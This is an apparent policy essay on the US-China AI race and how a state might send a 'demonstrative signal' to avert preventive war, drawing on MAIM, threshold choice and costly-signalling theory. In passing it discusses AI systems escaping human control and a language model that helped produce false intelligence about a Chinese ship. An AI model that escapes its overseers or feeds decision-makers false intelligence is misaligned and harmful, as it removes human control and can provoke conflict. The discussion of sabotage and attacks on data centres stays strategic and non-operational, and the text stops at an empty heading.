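# Demonstrative signals to halt a dangerous AI race before open conflict

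## The AI race and the state that falls behind

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, make the strongest publicly available models. The best Chinese models, many of them free to download, are some months behind. Several American developers openly aim to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, and then *superintelligence*, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Chinese government's aims are less clear. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes AGI as a rising priority in China that does not guide the AI community there as it does in Silicon Valley.

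A lead of a few months would matter little in most industries, but in AI it might feed on itself, because a developer with good enough systems could use them to design the next ones. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) see some chance that this feedback, added to the country's existing advantages, would bring it to very powerful AI well before anyone else. They write that this might lead to new "wonder weapons", devastating cyberattacks and expertly designed influence operations. In the extreme case, the leader would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so.

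There are good reasons to doubt that such an advantage is possible against a state with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon sets them out in a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. To be safe from retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroys the rival's whole arsenal or a near-perfect defence. The leader could not test either under real conditions beforehand. The defender can also use decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

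That argument may be right and still not prevent a war. Karl Mueller, a defence analyst writing in the same volume, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its true state. A government that expects to lose the race may fear that the winner will use its lead to destroy it as an independent state, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". It may also think it will soon be unable to prevent this. It might then consider a *preventive war*, begun now because a rival will, on present trends, be too strong later. (A pre-emptive war answers an attack that looks imminent.) Patell and Guest think a government that frightened could accept even a risk of nuclear escalation as the lesser danger.

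### Two ways to arrive at the same war

Wars are wasteful, so two governments that could foresee the outcome would normally do better to settle on those terms without fighting. Some political scientists therefore study what prevents such a settlement. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) distinguishes two obstacles, and how much a signal can achieve depends on which one is present.

One obstacle is that each state knows things about itself that the other does not, such as how strong its forces are or how much it would suffer to get its way, and each has reasons to exaggerate. The other side therefore has to guess how much to offer, and a more generous offer makes war less likely but gives up more. In an AI race, the leader may mistake its rival's alarm for bluster and press on when the rival is in fact ready to fight. The leader has then misjudged the rival's *resolve*, meaning how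 much a state is willing to suffer, up to war, over an issue. The rival can correct this mistake with a signal, an action that a bluffing state would not take.

The other obstacle remains even when both sides know everything, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two states must divide a prize worth 100 this year and another worth 100 next year. If the declining state fights now, it has an 80 percent chance of winning both prizes, and each side loses 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. War now is therefore worth 150 to the declining state (80 percent of 200, less 10). By next year its chance of winning will have dropped to 20 percent, with one prize left to fight over, so war will be worth only 10 to it and the rising state will have no reason to concede more than that. Even if the rising state hands over all of this year's prize, the declining state gets 110 from peace and 150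 from war, so it attacks.

In principle, a deal that gave the declining state 160 of the 200 and the rising state 40 would leave both better off than a war, which is worth only 30 to the rising state. But the rising state would have to hand over 60 next year, when nothing could make it hand over more than 10, so both sides know its promise is worthless. This is the *commitment problem*. Powell shows that when the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the rising state is certain to want to renege, and the declining state, foreseeing this, uses its strength while it has it. Neither side has misread the other, and a stronger warning would not change these payoffs.

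Patell and Guest argue that AI makes the problem worse in two ways. The gains from exploiting a decisive advantage could far exceed any penalty for breaking a promise, and the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds once dominance is within reach.

Stopping the shift itself would change the figures. If the rising state halts and the declining state keeps its 80 percent chance next year, war next year is worth 70 to the declining state. The rising state then has to concede that much, and a peaceful division becomes possible again. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, introduces the work of Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that most power shifts of this size come from deliberate military investment rather than economic growth. They also argue that the threat of preventive war can deter an investment the rival can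 see, which makes hidden investments more dangerous.

A signal alone cannot solve a commitment problem, but it can give the leader a reason to look for a solution. A leader persuaded that war is coming may halt or find some way to bind itself. The other side has to be able to check either step, because a promise alone leaves the cause of the war in place.

### How likely is preventive war?

Published opinion on this ranges widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme and Burdette and co-authors at the low extreme.

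In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, rival states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The proposal assumes that such bids would provoke attacks, based on the beliefs that sole possession of superintelligence could overturn nuclear deterrence and that promises will not help. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja described the second belief, an example of the commitment problem, when they wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to MAIM, starts from a very different assessment of the dangers and would rely on mutual restraint instead of threats.

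*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Zachary Burdette of RAND and Demelash, sets out the variables that push states towards preventive war and asks how each would apply to AGI. According to the abstract that circulates as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to act especially strong. It might also hold leaders back, since few will run great risks against a danger whose size and timing they cannot specify.

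The low estimate is therefore conditional. In the newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the RAND research as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He noted that telling policymakers how much AI may change the world seems plainly right, but could spread the belief that makes an attack tempting.

The two camps disagree less about how states behave than about what leaders will come to believe. A government has a strong motive to attack if it expects the winner's advantage to be overwhelming and permanent, but none if it sees AGI as a useful but ordinary technology. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think the same expectation of overwhelming advantage drives an all-out race. Patell and Guest add that a rival would need to be fairly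 sure that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to trample others. Doubt about any of these lowers the pressure to attack. For now the low estimate seems better supported, given Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons and how much a frightened government would have to assume without proof. But that estimate depends on what leaders currently believe, which a few striking advances in AI could change in months.

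### What a demonstrative signal is

A *demonstrative signal* is a single visible act meant to change what a rival believes, not to defeat the rival or destroy its programme. The *sender* is the state that gives the signal, and the *receiver* is the state whose AI programme it concerns. The sender wants the receiver to believe that the sender sees the programme as a threat to its own survival and is ready to act. No state is known to have sent exactly this kind of signal about AI. Most of the evidence on how well one would work comes by analogy from nuclear crises and other confrontations.

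Four neighbouring acts are easy to confuse with it.

An ultimatum is a demand in words, with a deadline and a penalty. A sender may attach one to a demonstrative signal, but the signal itself is an action, and it has to be more convincing than words alone.

A standing deterrent threat applies to a rival continuously and covers a whole class of conduct, as in nuclear deterrence and as it would under MAIM. A demonstrative signal happens on a particular day, and a state might well use one because others have stopped taking its standing threat seriously.

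Covert sabotage aims to cause damage, and it usually works best when the victim blames a software fault. It may slow a programme by a year without showing the victim anything about the saboteur's resolve. Mueller's warning about attribution matters here, since cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations can all stay hidden.

A first strike is meant to remove the rival's ability to continue the race, so if it works, the rival's beliefs afterwards hardly matter. A demonstrative signal leaves most of that ability intact and relies on the rival deciding to stop. If the signal itself uses force, for instance against one data centre out of many, the rival may be unable to tell it from a first strike.

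Four tests decide whether a signal of this kind does its work, and every case in the following sections has to face them:

1. The receiver notices it.
2. The receiver understands it, which means connecting the act with its own AI programme and knowing what would satisfy the sender.
3. The receiver believes it.
4. The signal does not drive the receiver to retaliate.

The tests conflict. A secret act is less likely to provoke retaliation but is easy to miss, while a violent one is hard to miss or doubt but invites violence in return. AI adds a complication to the second test, because the programme in question may belong to a company. The sender might see no difference between a company's programme and a state's. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power. Officials in Washington,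 who know how loosely they control their own AI companies, might not realise that a message about a private laboratory was meant for them.

### Where the two governments stand in late 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. In Beijing in May, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Both governments afterwards spoke of "strategic stability". Liu compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and found that the two governments meant different things by the term.

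Motives could also be misread. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the next summit, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead. Even an invitation to talk can be taken as an admission of weakness, and a subtler signal may be at least as easy to misread.

The Washington summit of September 24 produced the most concrete results. According to the White House fact sheet, as summarised in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two sides will hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and open a communication channel for incidents. They did not settle which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. They also agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, which is unhelpful for a state that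 may one day need to warn about superintelligence in the narrower sense. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

The two sides again gave different accounts of their third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it did not mention a military agreement (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained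 how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The dispute over American restrictions on advanced AI chips continued throughout (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

The incident channel would help a state that wants to send a signal explain an act that the receiver might otherwise misread, but it does little to make the receiver believe the sender. Neither government accepts a limit on how capable its AI may become in any of these accounts, so a sender could not point to a broken agreement.

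The CNAS report, published in August between the first two summits, divides the AGI race into four phases. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is on the cusp of it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. A demonstrative signal fits the second phase best. Much earlier, few people would see the danger that the signal was meant to protest. By the third phase, the leading state might no longer have to listen. But CNAS warns that the phases could blur, because AGI may not arrive at a single moment or in a form that outsiders can observe.

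Most writing on preventive attack treats the United States as the leader and China as the frightened rival. CNAS also considers the reverse. It urges Washington to run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. It also recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of the most advanced systems. The exercise would depend on this tracking, because players could not decide when to intervene without knowing how close China was to AGI.

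## Choosing the threshold to warn about

A state's *threshold*, or red line, is the stage in a rival's AI development that it declares or believes it cannot tolerate. CNAS wants the US government to track China's progress towards AGI, but tracking only helps a government that has chosen its threshold. A state that chooses badly may waste its signal by sending it too early or too late.

A usable threshold meets four conditions. The sender can tell from outside when the rival has crossed it. Crossing it really increases the danger, since otherwise the warning looks like a pretext. Both governments understand the threshold to be the same point. And enough time remains afterwards for the receiver to understand the warning, argue about it at home and stop. Much of this matches a checklist that David Abecassis drew from the literature on deterrence for *Refining MAIM*, a work from the Machine Intelligence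 Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence. Abecassis adds that the rival must have no way to reach the dangerous result without crossing the threshold.

Two governments that have never agreed on a line may still be able to meet the third condition, because people can sometimes settle on the same point without discussing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a time or place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person picked the booth, which had no special merit as a meeting place, because the other person would probably pick it too. This makes the booth a *focal point*.

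Schelling thought that warring sides tend to converge on simple limits. Armies stop at rivers and old boundaries, such as the 38th parallel in Korea. In the Second World War they mostly kept to "no gas", a rule that needs no explanation, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much and where. An AI threshold needs to be similarly simple. A score on a particular test might measure danger very well and still be hard for two frightened governments to converge on.

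### MAIM and its escalation ladder

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious threshold, because a state retaliates only once an attack is under way. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage a project before it has harmed anyone, so they need some way to decide which project to sabotage and when.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) begins with the claim that a rival with vastly more powerful AI threatens other states' survival whether or not it keeps control of that AI. If it keeps control, it might use the AI to find hidden submarines or shoot down retaliating missiles. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Fearon's doubts about defeating a nuclear arsenal weaken the argument for the first case but don't affect the second.

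They then expect governments to see the danger and act before it arrives. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. They also think sabotage is much easier than protection, since the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres that nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles, and spies and hackers could also get in. They conclude that a state aware of this will not bid for dominance, because it can expect any sufficiently frightened rival to disable the project first. Critics doubt that sabotage would do much more than delay a project.

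The three authors rank the possible attacks by severity on an *escalation ladder*. Spying is the lowest rung, followed by hidden sabotage, cyberattacks that the victim is bound to notice, and physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The top rung is broader hostilities, including threats against things unconnected with AI. The authors want rivals to discuss the rungs in advance, so that a state hit by a cyberattack recognises it as a response to its AI programme and does not mistake it for the start of a war.

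In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy puts rough probabilities on the argument, taking the case where the United States leads and China is the saboteur. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects that, Delaney gives about a 60 percent chance that it responds with attacks that set American AI back by at least six months. If it attacks, Delaney gives about a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

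The same figures, which are one analyst's guesses, imply a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to yield. A well-timed signal is supposed to prevent that war. One reason Delaney gives for doubting that China would act at all is that there is no clear line for the United States to cross.

### Five places to draw the line

The size of a training run is the obvious place to start. Large runs need large data centres, which satellites can photograph. Size can also be set at a round number, which rivals could settle on without negotiating. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already uses one, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

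But the same amount of computing achieves more every year. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on different combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a run in 2025 could match one about 44 times larger from 2019. The largest of these runs used a millionth of the EU's computing threshold, and the tests were easy, so the figure for the most advanced systems may be quite different. Still, a computing limit that looked strict in 2019 would have been loose by 2025.

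In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold draws the same lesson from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He notes that its R1 model cost considerably less to develop than its American rivals and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a satellite can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are computing. In his example, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that a surge towards superintelligence has begun, when China is really preparing a nationwide cloud service.

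Abecassis would accept this weakness in exchange for a line that outsiders can monitor. The MIRI essay suggests moving the threshold much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, and using deterrence to prevent any development of advanced AI. A sender in late 2026 would be too late for most such lines, which American companies crossed years ago. It could still object to further growth, but it would be asking the receiver to give up AI's ordinary benefits as well as the dangerous ones, which makes compliance far less likely.

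A government could instead warn about what a model can do. According to Abecassis, the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. These are more directly related to the danger than computing power is, but they are harder to observe. Even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and further training can extend its abilities after testing. A foreign government would have to judge these capabilities from a distance, often before the developer releases anything.

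General measures of capability tend to show trends rather than a moment to act. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four metrics, mostly because of models trained to reason through problems. Such acceleration would be a good reason to worry, but a government could not use it to decide exactly when to send its warning.

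Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer a third line, the start of fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Suppose one AI could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its developer ran 10,000 copies. Even if the whole effort sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. This line tracks danger best, because the process could produce either a decisive advantage or a loss of control. It also has some of the simplicity that Schelling looked for, since a president could state it as "no AI research without humans".

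The start, however, would be a matter of degree. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, has been trying to measure how much AI already speeds up the work. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. From this, Thomas Kwa infers in METR's *Notes* that coding tools plausibly more than double what each researcher there gets done. In July, METR (2026) reported two estimates by researchers of their own gains, one of about four times and one of about two, and urged caution about both. If researchers cannot tell whether AI has doubled or quadrupled their own output, a foreign intelligence service will struggle to tell when the work stopped depending on humans.

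Estimates of how much time would remain also differ. Abecassis thinks a recursion could move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond, and calls it about the latest line anyone could draw. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections give months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If they are right, a signal sent at the start could still work. But that time would have to be enough to detect the recursion, decide to act, send the signal and let the receiver respond, and outsiders are most likely to miss a recursion that starts slowly.

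Burying or hardening data centres has almost the opposite strengths as a threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that underground construction takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary site, which would give a rival years to notice and object. The paper compares hardening to the missile defences that Washington and Moscow restricted in 1972 because a state that could not be hurt might be tempted to strike first. It warns that even rumours of such a project could frighten a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening despite protests as confirmation of hostile intent.

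Hardening alone is a weak basis for a warning unless the two governments have discussed beforehand what it would mean, because it could either protect a bid for dominance or be a sensible precaution. Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient AI industry because it would make attacks less attractive. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests concealing, dispersing and hardening parts of the industry. Commercial data centres have also come under military attack, which gives their owners an ordinary reason to protect them.

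That leaves a loss of control, where an AI system escapes the people responsible for it. The sender's and receiver's interests overlap most here, because the receiver is in danger too. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a state's allies would be alarmed. But a serious case would fail the fourth condition, since a warning about an AI that nobody can stop would come too late to help. Lesser incidents might come first. Mazarr expects a chain of them, in which AI systems spontaneously cause harm without giving any state a decisive advantage. A sender could tie its warning to one of these incidents if it could make the danger clear without appearing to exploit an accident.

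None of the five lines meets all four conditions. Outsiders can see buildings, but the changes that matter most happen in software. A sender might do better to use two lines. It could respond to large new data centres or a programme of hardening with questions and a demand for inspections, and reserve its signal for evidence that a rival was handing AI research over to machines. It would then at least avoid basing a grave warning on a satellite photograph.

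### Does the line have to be exact?

Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM's lack of a clear line is a basic defect. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, good visibility and confidence that retaliation will succeed. They judge that MAIM lacks four of the seven and that the other three are doubtful. They see no equivalent of a nuclear launch, because the leader can advance by "salami slicing", in steps so small that none seems worth a war.

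Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it matters less whether a state can strike back after an attack or identify the attacker. Their reply addresses some of the seven features, but not the trigger or visibility. A state that plans to act first has a greater need to see what its rival is doing than a state that plans to hit back.

Their other answer is that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test them. Laws also use inexact words like "reasonable". Delaney argues that Russia is more careful in Europe because no rule states exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO member shoots it down.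 A vague line also spares a leader the embarrassment of failing to enforce an exact one, as happened to the United States over chemical weapons in Syria.

These examples are better than they first look, but they differ from AI because a state gives up little by staying well clear of the line when the forbidden act is blacking out a rival's power grid. An AI developer that stays well clear of a vague line gives up money and perhaps its lead, so it has a strong reason to creep forward and see what happens. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that vagueness has limits, and say that a threshold like "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations. "Superintelligence" may now be no better, since Washington and Beijing have agreed to use the term for AI in general.

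Ambiguity also suits a standing threat better than a single act. A government can leave its rival unsure for years about what would provoke it, but when it sends a signal, it has to make clear which step it objects to and what would satisfy it, or the rival will not know how to comply. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if all other communication fails, an early act of sabotage can itself tell the rival that it has crossed a line. That may work, but the rival would learn where the line was only when it was punished for crossing it.

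Abecassis raises a problem with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes using the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to allow inspections. To threaten sabotage over a particular line, a state must be able to see when its rival crosses it, and it may not be able to see that without inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as AI services that are not dangerous or assets unrelated to AI. Abecassis regards this as unprecedented, and states have good reason to resist it as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and negotiate verification later, which solves the problem only if spying is good enough at the start to detect when a rival crosses the line.

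Arnold doubts that a rival's progress would be easy to track. Intelligence agencies would have to follow many laboratories, some spread over several sites, and watch for advances in algorithms as well as hardware. Spying on a rival's progress also looks much like stealing its technology, so it could itself raise tensions. Arnold's worst case is a spiral in which each side thinks the other suspects a breakthrough and is about to attack, and so decides to attack first.

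Early in the debate, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that it would be very hard to know when the critical moment of danger had arrived. They expected each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Mazarr has since gone further, arguing that if superintelligence comes through a thousand small steps, and comes to some fields long before others, no single moment will give one state total dominance. On this view, the lack of a threshold is mostly good news, because a frightened government never reaches a point where it must act or lose everything.

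Abecassis and Mazarr therefore agree that progress will probably look gradual but disagree about whether gradual progress is safe. That depends on whether a small lead stays small. If automated research can turn a few months' head start into an overwhelming lead, progress that looks gradual could still end in a sudden shift of power, and Mazarr's reassurance fails.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the gradual approach to AGI is the dangerous period. In a volume written with colleagues, Kreps describes a "pre-AGI zone" in which governments know that something transformative is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got, what they intend or what they would fight over. Kreps draws on Robert Jervis's work on the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that cannot tell defence from offence assume the worst,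 and may decide to strike while they can. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps concludes that a faster race might be safer if governments could observe some of it through published test results, computing use or energy consumption. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same volume, disagrees. He thinks speed itself causes accidents and crises because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

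For a state choosing a threshold, a short period of uncertainty leaves less time for misjudgement, but also less time between a warning and the event it warns about. Kreps's second condition, some openness about progress, would help however long that period lasts. But Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose by it if the other state hides its own.

### What a rival could read in OpenAI's figures

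In November 2026, OpenAI provided much of the openness that Kreps had in mind. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a record of how well the company's successive models predict text. Foreign governments could read this record, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that it gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

The figures concern *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

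Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record of 13 models since GPT-3.5 (2022) for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the record and found a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

A Chinese analyst looking for the start of automated research would find that bend alarming. Pachocki also wrote that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining, with AI contributing to the discoveries, was conceivable as soon as 2027 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Together, the bend and Pachocki's statement could look like evidence of the early stage of recursive self-improvement.

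A much more mundane explanation is that the bend comes from a backlog of human research. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then have made further quick gains by using previously unused computing power. The commenter treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know that it is true.

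Both accounts predict a sharp improvement in early 2026, so the curve cannot show which is right. An outsider would need to know who or what had produced the advances, and that information is inside the company. The record would also have been of little use as an alarm, because OpenAI published it nine months after the bend. If a recursion takes only months, a government relying on published figures could learn of one after it was over.

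Loss also leaves out the capability a model gains after pretraining through *reinforcement learning*, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. They scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A rival watching only the loss curve would have seen almost no change between them.

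Pachocki proposed using loss to set actual limits. Each developer would commit not to pass a shared level, set by loss and other measurements, until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. On December 4, Kaplan responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned of drawbacks to using loss as a limit. One drawback, in Lorica's summary, is that developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

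A loss figure would be a precise threshold between states, and a round number would be easy for both sides to remember. But a foreign government cannot check a test that a company runs on its own private code. The two companies' work is still useful to a sender. If developers regularly published loss alongside results from the later stages of training, and an outside body repeated the tests, governments would at least be arguing about the same numbers. Without that, a nervous rival that sees a bend like the one in February has reason to worry but cannot find out whether the worry is justified.

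### A false alarm about a ship

A threshold is only as reliable as the intelligence used to judge whether a rival has crossed it. In September 2026 CNN reported that a language model had helped produce false intelligence about a Chinese ship, and that the mistake nearly led to an interception. This is a small example of Arnold's false positive, and it came close to causing a confrontation between nuclear-armed states.

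Reports about a ship are easy to check because it has a name and a position, and another vessel or an aircraft can go and look at it. Evidence that a laboratory had automated its research would be harder to check because it would consist largely of messages, code and accounts from informants. Agencies would probably use language models to sift and translate this evidence, which could introduce false claims. Arnold adds that a rival might plant false information to hide its progress, perhaps with the help of AI.

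The pressure to act quickly makes such errors more dangerous. If an agency believes that a recursion will take only a few months, each week spent checking a report looks like a week lost. This pressure is a reason to prefer thresholds that leave more time, even if they mark the danger less exactly. It is also a reason for a sender to ask the rival about a suspicion before acting on it, for instance through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to open in September, because a question is much easier to withdraw than a signal. The rival might lie, but it might have an innocent explanation, as a company with two years of delayed research would.

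## Why a signal must cost something

Once a government has chosen a threshold and believes that its rival is about to cross it, its easiest course is to tell the rival, in private or in public, that the AI programme threatens its survival and that it will fight to stop it. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2004) explains why this rarely works. If a statement were enough to make an opponent give way, every leader would make it, including those with no intention of fighting, so the opponent would have no reason to believe it.

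In an AI race, a state that only wants to slow down a commercial competitor would gain by claiming to fear conquest, and it could use the same words as a state that does. The receiver would rather not believe the warning, because it would lose money and perhaps its lead by halting.

Slantchev notes that how much two sides can learn from costless talk depends heavily on how far their interests conflict. Talk can therefore be of some use in warning about accidents. If a rival warns that a laboratory is losing control of its AI system, the receiver has its own reasons to check. A threat of war is much harder to believe, because the sender gains from being taken seriously whether or not the threat is true.

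In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described a way round this kind of problem. Employers cannot see how able a job applicant is, and every applicant will claim to be able. But if less able people find a degree much harder to finish, having one is good evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful. The employer can work out who would have thought the degree worth the trouble, without having to trust the applicant.

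A *costly signal* is an act that the receiver believes because a state that did not mean it would lose too much by doing it. A state that does mean it need not lose anything. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) stresses that a signal's credibility depends on the loss to a hypothetical dishonest sender. For example, a state that was going to fight anyway loses nothing by accepting a heavy penalty for backing down.

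### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can incur a cost now, for example by mobilising troops, or create a cost that they will suffer only if they fail to carry out a threat. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ in both when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining the two distinctions gives four mechanisms, of which Fearon had named two.

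A *sunk cost* is one that the sender pays immediately and cannot recover, whatever it does later. A government would incur one if it ordered its companies to destroy AI chips they had already bought from manufacturers in the receiver's country. Pure cases are rare because most of what governments spend money on in a crisis is also useful.

With *tied hands*, the sender loses something only if it later fails to do what it said. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea to Schelling's work in the 1950s, when the United States needed to make its threats to fight for distant interests believable. In an AI race, a parliament might pass a law that ends all trade with the receiver once the receiver automates its AI research. A leader who then did nothing would have to break the law or ask for its repeal. The more familiar version is a public threat, which a leader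 cannot drop without incurring *audience costs*, the harm a leader suffers for visibly backing down.

With an *installment cost*, the sender commits itself to future costs that it must bear whatever it does. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but running it is an installment cost, and the running costs soon exceed the cost of building it. Quek puts the specialised infrastructure for storing nuclear weapons at existing airbases at $384 million in total, and estimates that maintaining just one base costs about $260 million a year. In an AI race, the sender might impose a long embargo on materials that the receiver's chip makers need, which would hurt its own exporters every month. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling*, a teaching page, notes that sanctions can act as costly signals because they are economically wasteful. But a government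 can lift sanctions. Quek separates installments that the sender cannot escape from those it might stop paying, and a receiver could reasonably suspect that the exporters would get the embargo lifted.

With a *reducible cost*, the sender pays at once but recovers part of the payment if it does what it said. Suppose a government moves its hospitals, banks and power companies off cloud services that the receiver's companies run. Much of that money is wasted if peace lasts, but in a war the move prevents a great deal of damage, so the government has less to lose by fighting. Quek describes two other ways of recovering the cost. The sender may have paid early for weapons it would need anyway, or a leader who raised an unpopular tax for defence may look wise once the war comes.

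Quek thinks that reducible costs help to explain an old puzzle. Robert Jervis observed that President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 cost little and barely improved the American military position, so Moscow had good reason to discount them. But they included a civil defence programme and plans for fallout shelters, which are mostly useful to a government that thinks it may have to fight. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, and Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received that report shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement. He had also just learned that American forces were on a very high alert and that Washington seemed about to intervene in Cuba, so it is impossible to say how much the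 hospital report influenced him.

### A worked example

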